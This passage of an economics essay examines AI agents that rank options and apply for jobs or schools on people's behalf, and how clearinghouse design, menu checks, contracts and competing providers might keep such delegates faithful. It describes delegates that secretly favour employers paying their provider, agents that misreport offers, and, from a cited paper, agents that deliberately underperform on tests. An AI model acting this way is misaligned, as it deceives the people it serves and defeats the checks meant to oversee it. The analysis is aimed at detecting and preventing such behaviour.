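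Existing consumer law covers only part of the problem. Liu points out that the EU's Digital Services Act forbids interfaces that materially distort users' choices, but gives no test for whether an agent's advice does so. European financial rules come closer, because they require investment firms to seek the best possible result for clients. A regulator can compare the price of a trade with other prices at the time, but to judge Ana's agent in a similar way, it would first have to decide what the best possible job for her was.

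Liability has similar gaps. Shahidi and colleagues describe as unresolved whether to hold people liable only when they were careless or to hold companies liable even when they were careful. The EU's 2024 product liability directive takes the second approach and covers software, including later updates. But it compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would seldom help someone whose agent had found them the wrong job.

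## Can mechanism design keep delegates faithful?

Even if a regulator can't tell which job was best for Ana, the market's rules could perhaps give her delegate no reason to pick the wrong one. Mechanism design, the branch of economics behind the clearinghouses for doctors and schools, studies how to design such rules. Under deferred acceptance, a proposer can't gain by submitting a false preference list. But this guarantee applies to the preferences of whoever chooses the list, and when a delegate chooses it, those preferences may not be Ana's.

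### What a clearinghouse cannot see

Ana's true preferences are u, and her delegate acts on preferences v. The two may differ because the delegate misunderstood her, because an employer pays the delegate's provider, or because the delegate counts any job as a success. If the mechanism is strategy-proof for Ana's side, reporting v gets the best obtainable result according to v, but that result could be poor according to u.

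No mechanism can correct for an unfaithful delegate using the submitted lists alone. Two markets could be identical except that Ana prefers firm X in one and firm Y in the other, while her delegate acts in both as if she preferred Y. The clearinghouse receives the same lists in both markets, so it has to treat them the same way. If she could get either firm, she ends up with the wrong one in one of the markets. Fines and rewards based on the lists don't help, because they would also be the same in both. This is an informal argument from the definitions, not a theorem from the literature. It implies that telling the two markets apart takes information that doesn't come through the delegate, such as an answer from Ana.

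Strategy-proofness limits who can benefit from a delegate's mistake. If everyone else's lists stay fixed, a proposer can't do better than by submitting her true list, so an error by Ana's delegate either hurts her or makes no difference to her. A receiver may gain from its own delegate's error. If X's delegate wrongly believes that X would refuse Ana, X gets Ben, its first choice, and has no reason to correct the mistake.

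### The revelation principle

The revelation principle, a theorem from the 1970s, seems to offer more. It states that whatever a mechanism achieves when people act strategically, another mechanism can achieve by asking for their preferences and giving them no reason to lie. In Boston's old school assignment system, for example, families often gained by ranking a safe school first. A designer could work out each family's best strategy, given what the others do, and write a program that carries it out. Families would tell the program their true preferences, and it would submit the list that served them best under the Boston rules, so they couldn't gain by lying to it.

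That program is a delegate, and the theorem assumes that it is loyal. Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, drops this assumption and asks when people should describe themselves honestly to their own agent. The answer depends on the most they could gain by lying to it, which is the difference between the best result it would get them after any other description and the result it gets them after an honest one.

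Suppose Y pays Ana's provider, and her delegate puts Y first whenever she says she would accept it. If she honestly says she prefers X but would accept Y, the delegate lists Y first and she gets Y. If she says she would refuse Y, the delegate lists only X and she gets X. The clearinghouse is strategy-proof for Ana, but she has to lie to her own delegate to get X.

A delegate with no gap may still be a bad one. If Ana's delegate listed only Y whatever she told it, she would gain nothing by lying to it.

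Even an agent that is trying to help its user can give that user a reason to misreport. *Auctions Between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021), by Yoav Kolumbus and Noam Nisan, studies a setting in which two people each tell a software agent what an item is worth to them, and the agents learn how to bid over many auctions. In second-price auctions, where bidding your true value is the best strategy, a user can gain by exaggerating the value to their own agent. In first-price auctions, where bidding your true value is a bad strategy, users do better by telling their agents the truth. The companion paper, *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021), concludes that a system's incentive properties may not hold when people use it through learning agents.

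Restrictions on agents can have the same effect. Dube had 25 language models bid for clients in a simulated first-price auction, where the best bid was half of what the item was worth to the client. A cap then cut the part of any bid above 40 by 60%. If a client truthfully reported a value of 200, the model bid 100 and the cap reduced the bid to 64. By claiming a value of 380, the same client could get the best bid of 100. With all 25 models, clients could gain by exaggerating. When five of the models instead chose from a short menu of allowed bids that included the best one, clients did best by telling the truth to four of them. Because Dube imposed the cap on the models, the experiment illustrates the theory but doesn't measure how loyal the models are.

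Dube leaves matching markets to future work, but the lesson seems to carry over. Suppose a city lets families list 12 schools. If a delegate ranks all 500 schools and the website deletes everything after the twelfth, a family with little chance at the popular schools has reason to tell its delegate, falsely, that it dislikes them. If the delegate knows about the limit and picks the 12 that give the family the best prospects, the family can be honest.

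### What strategy-proof rules can still do

When a mechanism is strategy-proof for one side of the market, participants on that side gain nothing from strategic skill in ranking their options. Under the Boston mechanism, a family with a clever delegate can take a school place from a family with a naive one. Under deferred acceptance, a cheap model does as well for a proposer as an expensive one, provided both have the right ranking. An advantage like the one Claude Opus had over Haiku in Project Deal would therefore disappear when proposers submit their rankings. It could still arise in interviews and descriptions, and the receiving side would still benefit from a cleverer delegate, since no stable mechanism is strategy-proof for both sides.

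These rules also make it easier to recognise an unfaithful delegate. Under the Boston mechanism, a delegate that ranks Ana's second choice first may be serving her well, but she can't tell without understanding its strategy. If workers propose under deferred acceptance, the delegate has no good reason to change her ranking, so any change means it has made a mistake or is unfaithful. The clearinghouse could send her a copy of the list it submitted, which she could check in a few minutes if it had 15 names, but not if it had 1,000.

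Even so, a delegate that knows its principal's preferences may still submit the wrong list, as Hoshino and colleagues found.

### Rules that are obviously safe

In 2017 the economist Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard, obvious strategy-proofness, for people who have trouble seeing why honesty is safe. Whenever a participant has to choose, the worst possible outcome of an honest choice must be at least as good as the best possible outcome of a dishonest one, so the participant doesn't need to think about what anyone else might do.

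Letting workers pick jobs in turn meets this standard. When Ana's turn comes, she takes her favourite of the remaining jobs, and nothing else she could do would get her a better one. *Stable Matching Mechanisms are Not Obviously Strategy-Proof* (2015), by Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski, points out that the same rule no longer meets the standard if everyone has to submit a ranking in advance. An honest list might get Ana her third choice if the others pick first, while a false list might get her second choice if they don't. To see that she should be honest, she would have to realise that the false list is never better than the honest one in the same situation.

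Deferred acceptance can sometimes be run in an obviously safe way. In the market of four, Y ranks Ana first and X ranks Ben first. Suppose the clearinghouse knows the firms' rankings and asks Ana whether she prefers Y to X. If she does, she gets Y and Ben gets X. If she prefers X, the clearinghouse asks Ben whether he prefers X to Y. If he does, he gets X and Ana gets Y. If not, he gets Y and she gets X. The result is always the same as under deferred acceptance, and Ana risks nothing by saying that she prefers X, because she will get Y if she doesn't get X.

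Ashlagi and Gonczarowski proved that no stable mechanism is obviously strategy-proof for either side in every market, however the clearinghouse asks its questions. Such a mechanism does exist when employers rank the workers similarly enough. For example, if all employers have the same ranking, the workers can pick jobs in that order.

A capable delegate may not need an obvious rule, since it can follow a proof. An obvious rule mainly helps the principal, who can see from the record that her delegate took Y when asking for X could not have hurt her. But the standard still applies to v, so if the delegate believes that Ana prefers Y, taking Y is obviously the right choice.

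### The menu check

A participant's menu is the set of partners they could obtain by varying their report while everyone else's reports stay fixed. Peter Hammond proved in 1979 that a mechanism is strategy-proof exactly when it always gives each participant their favourite from their menu. Their report can't change the menu, only which partner they get from it, so they do best by reporting honestly.

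Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2022), in *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms*, found a simple way to work out a worker's menu when workers propose. The method is to run deferred acceptance without that worker and with the firms proposing. The menu contains every firm that would rather have the worker than whoever it got.

Without Ana, X and Y both make an offer to Ben. He prefers Y, so X gets nobody. X would rather have Ana than nobody, and Y would rather have her than Ben, so both firms are on her menu.

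Now suppose her delegate falsely ranks Y first, so that she gets Y and Ben gets X. As before, no blocking pair reveals the lie. But if the clearinghouse shows Ana her menu, she sees that she could have had X, which means her delegate's list was wrong. The delegate can't hide this by submitting a different list, because her menu depends only on the other participants' lists.

This check would catch some of the problems that delegates can cause, but not all of them:

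| What went wrong | What the check shows |
|---|---|
| Ana's delegate ranks Y above X | Ana sees that she could have had X |
| Ben's delegate ranks X first to help X | Ben sees that he could have had Y, but Ana sees only Y on her menu |
| A false application by Dan's delegate hurts Ana and Ben but costs him nothing | Nothing, because Dan still gets his favourite |
| Ana's delegate describes her so badly that X won't hire her | Nothing, because X isn't on her menu |

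The check is much less work for Ana than ranking the whole market, and it is easiest for workers who face a lot of competition. Gonczarowski and colleagues use menus to re-derive the large effect of adding one participant to a balanced market with random preferences. With 10,000 firms, their result implies that a worker's menu typically has about nine firms if there is one more worker than firms, and about 1,100 if the numbers are equal. Ana could look through nine firms herself, but for 1,100 she would need help from another agent, preferably one from a different provider.

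The check doesn't work for receivers. When workers propose, X can get Ana by reporting honestly or Ben by falsely reporting that it would refuse Ana, so both workers are on its menu. X might see Ben there and conclude that its delegate had failed, even though the delegate had reported honestly. Receivers who saw their menus would also learn which lies would have got them a better match.

A menu also reveals something about other people. If Ana knows that X ranks Ben above her and she finds X on her menu, she can infer that Y is above X on Ben's list. One menu reveals little, but a provider with thousands of clients could combine their menus and infer much of everyone else's preferences. To reveal less, the clearinghouse could pick one firm at random from Ana's menu and ask whether she would have preferred it to her match. This check would catch fewer errors, but over many clients it could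 still identify a bad provider.

Once the clearinghouse has announced the results, Ana can't fix the mistake by calling X, because X now has Ben and prefers him. Y also has its first choice, so neither firm would agree to rerun the match. Checking a provisional result would let her correct her list first, but each correction can change other people's menus, so the process might take several rounds. The guarantee that honesty is best applies when people report only once, and it may not hold if they can revise their lists after seeing what they would get.

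In a companion experiment that Gonczarowski and colleagues ran with Guy Ishai in 2024, many participants learned to work out matches from the menu description, though they found it harder than the traditional one. Participants best understood that honesty was safe when the researchers explained only that the menu didn't depend on their own list, and left out how to calculate it. A short explanation like this could also help with delegation, because a family that understands it has no reason to move a safe school to the top before giving its ranking to an agent.

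### Paying for results

Another approach is to change the delegate's incentives. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) argues for paying AI agents by results. It assumes that an agent or its provider maximises its payment minus the cost of the work. With a fixed fee, the provider does best by saving on computing power. If it charges per token of text processed, as many do, it may use expensive computation without doing the job better. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) studies performance-based contracts for a provider that chooses which model to use and how much effort to buy from it. In tests on mathematics and general knowledge questions, simple learning programs for the two parties settled on contracts close to the theory's recommendations.

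Those questions have right answers, but nobody can mark a job or a marriage as correct. Suppose Ana's provider earns $1,000 if she is still in her job after a year. She would be happier at X, but there is only an 80% chance that she would stay there for a year, because other firms often recruit its employees. At Y, which is in a small town with few other employers, the chance is 90%. The provider expects to earn $800 if she works at X and $900 if she works at Y, so its delegate has a reason to rank Y first. Strategy-proof rules then make this ranking the best one for the provider to submit, even though Ana would be happier at X.

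Paying the provider according to Ana's satisfaction would bring the provider's preferences closer to hers, but she could save money by claiming to be unhappy. Charging her a fixed fee would avoid this, with her rating deciding only how the fee is split between the provider and charity. A low rating might still reflect bad luck, for instance if no good firm wanted her. The menu check could correct for that by making payment depend on whether she got her favourite among the firms she could have had. But then the provider would have no reason to improve her menu by preparing her for interviews.

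Payment also may not motivate the software at all. *Teaming Up with AI* acknowledges that it partly treats agents and their providers as the same thing, and Shahidi and colleagues note that AI agents get no satisfaction from money. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) states as a design condition that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's behaviour can respond to it. A bonus might lead the provider to train a better model next year without changing the model that writes Ana's list today.

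In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) study rewards for the agent itself, which can include reinforcement in training or permission to take some actions and not others. The designer knows neither what the agent wants nor what it can do, but the agent can't pretend to have abilities it lacks. They prove a new version of the revelation principle, in which the designer needs to consider only mechanisms that lead the agent to report its preferences and abilities honestly and then follow its instructions.

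How much this helps depends on how agents' ability relates to their bias. In one of the paper's examples, a designer tests an agent before deciding what to let it do, and the agent may deliberately do badly. If more capable agents are less biased, the designer can do as well as if she knew each agent's ability and bias. If more capable agents are more biased, testing is useless, and the best she can do is give every agent the same permissions. In another example, each agent's reward depends on what a rival agent does. If the designer knows roughly how the agents' biases are related, this competition can produce nearly ideal behaviour.

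In all these examples, the designer knows what a good result is but not how far the agent's aims differ from it. That describes a provider whose delegates may secretly favour certain employers reasonably well, but not a delegate that has misunderstood Ana, because the designer would need to know her preferences to reward the delegate for following them.

### Asking the principal first

The simplest safeguard is to let the delegate search for matches but not accept them. In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, a comment on the survey by Shahidi and colleagues, Rothschild distinguishes agents that assist from agents that transact, and argues that mistakes matter much more when agents transact. Shahidi and colleagues also think that agents must learn when to act alone and when to ask.

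Confirmation protects Ana from a job she would hate, but it does much less to protect her from a second-best one. If her delegate brings her an offer from Y and she likes Y well enough, she will probably say yes without knowing that X was possible. She also relies on the delegate's account of the offer, and Pan and colleagues found that such accounts can be false.

Consulting people also slows the market down. In a clearinghouse, letting people refuse their final match would undo part of the result. If one doctor in twenty refused, a match the size of the American residency match would have about 2,000 posts to fill again, and some of the doctors who took those posts would leave other posts empty.

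Having Ana check the list before the match is probably better. She can't read 1,000 names, but she can answer 20 questions such as "would you rather work here or there?" If her delegate has put 5% of all pairs in the wrong order, 20 questions about randomly chosen pairs have a 64% chance of revealing at least one error. Questions about firms that are likely to want her would be more useful, because a wrong order among firms that would never hire her does no harm. The clearinghouse should choose the questions, since a dishonest delegate would avoid the pairs it had switched.

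### Competition among agents

Ana might not need a faithful delegate if several unfaithful ones had to compete for her. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can work when the agents' biases roughly cancel out.

Suppose two providers advise Ana on choosing between X and Y. Both want her to be happy, but one also gets a bonus if she joins X, and the other gets the same bonus if she joins Y. The average of their goals is her happiness plus half a bonus, whichever firm she joins. This average therefore ranks the firms exactly as she does, although neither provider does.

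More generally, the theorem requires some weighted average of the providers' goals, plus a constant, to be within ε of the user's own. In the version with the fewest other conditions, the providers commit to how they will behave, and the user then picks the one that would serve her best. In any equilibrium (where no provider could gain by changing its behaviour alone), she does at most 2ε worse than she would with a perfectly aligned provider.

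Suppose Ana were more than 2ε worse off than she would be with a perfectly aligned provider. Any provider could then win her over by behaving as a perfectly aligned one would. In equilibrium, no provider would gain from this change, so the weighted average of their goals wouldn't rise. But that average is almost the same as Ana's own goal, so she could gain at most 2ε, which contradicts the assumption.

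The size of ε depends on which firms pay which providers. Suppose the bonus is worth four points on Ana's happiness scale. If a third firm, Z, pays nobody, even the best average is biased against Z, so ε is 1 and Ana could lose up to two points. If Y pays every provider, competition does not protect her from the bias they share, so ε is 2 and she could lose up to four points, the full value of the bonus.

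Collina and colleagues tested whether such averages exist. They used 100 variations of a prompt to create language models with slightly different judgements, and looked for the weighted average that came closest to a target. For ethical questions, where the target was itself a language model, the best average had about half the error of the best single model. For people's average film ratings, its error was about 25–30% of the best single model's, but an unweighted average did worse than that model. They also simulated the competition with up to six providers, and the user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts.

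Several of the theorem's assumptions would be hard to meet in a matching market. The theorem assumes that Ana knows how well each provider would serve her, which is hard to judge from results alone. It also assumes that providers care about what she ends up doing even when she picks another provider, as a firm's own adviser would. A provider that only wants her subscription might invest in seeming helpful instead. Finally, it assumes that she is free to act on the advice, but taking a job also requires the employer's consent. If better advice sends every worker to the same firm, most won't be hired. The theorem leaves this out because it has only one user.

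A modest version still looks useful. Ana could have delegates from three providers each write a list, and decide for herself only where they disagree. This would expose a commission that only one of them receives, but not an error they all share, and different models often make the same mistakes.

### Deferred acceptance in new markets

According to Shahidi and colleagues, the difficulty of writing complete rankings has kept deferred acceptance out of markets such as ordinary hiring. An agent that could write them would remove this obstacle. Agents might also help people discover their preferences, for example by noticing that a home buyer always lingers over houses near parks.

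But a ranking requires information as well as patience, and doctors get that information from interviews. An agent that has only read job posts will rank employers by the quality of their posts. The matching would then be stable under the agents' lists, but not necessarily under the people's own preferences. With 1,000 workers and 1,000 jobs, there are a million possible pairs. If errors turned one in 10,000 of them into a blocking pair, about 100 pairs would have a reason to ignore the result, and delegates that kept searching would probably find them quickly.

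Long lists could also give employers more to gain from lying. The operator of a job site that earns more when searches take longer may not want a clearinghouse.

Timing is another obstacle. Medical residencies start on the same date, so it makes sense to fill them all at once, but someone who needs a programmer on Tuesday won't wait for a match in March. A site could run a match every day or every week, but each match would have fewer people, and an applicant might turn down this week's job in the hope of a better one next week. The usual guarantee that applicants do best by reporting their preferences honestly applies within a single match, so it doesn't cover the choice to wait for a later one.

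Pay need not be a major obstacle, because economists have extended deferred acceptance to matches that include terms such as salary. Gonczarowski and colleagues show that their method of finding menus also works in that setting. An agent could rank "X at $60,000" and "Y at $70,000" as separate options. This makes the lists much longer, but software can handle long lists far more easily than a person can.

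The best candidates are therefore markets where many places open at the same time and a written description covers most of what people care about. Internships, student projects and shifts within a large company are good examples. Dating is a poor candidate because people join whenever they like and often don't know what they want until they meet someone.

Agents could also ask questions that people are afraid to ask themselves. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of an applicant who wants to know about maternity leave but worries about what the question would reveal. If every applicant's agent had to ask every lawful question, asking would reveal nothing about her. The rule works only if no agent can skip questions, because skipping one would suggest that the applicant didn't need the answer.

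Rothschild objects that researchers often compare agents with an ideal nobody achieves, when they should compare them with the person who would otherwise do the job. Someone's preferences may also be vague or still changing, so a delegate that fails to match them isn't always at fault. This is a good argument for trying new clearinghouses, because people rank long lists badly, as Rusak and colleagues found, and an agent could rank them better without being perfect.

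But a delegate can meet the human standard and still be unfaithful. Suppose Ana would have found only her fifth choice by herself. Her first and second choices would both hire her, and her delegate places her at the second because that firm pays it a commission. She is better off than she would have been without help, and only her menu would show her that the delegate passed up her first choice.
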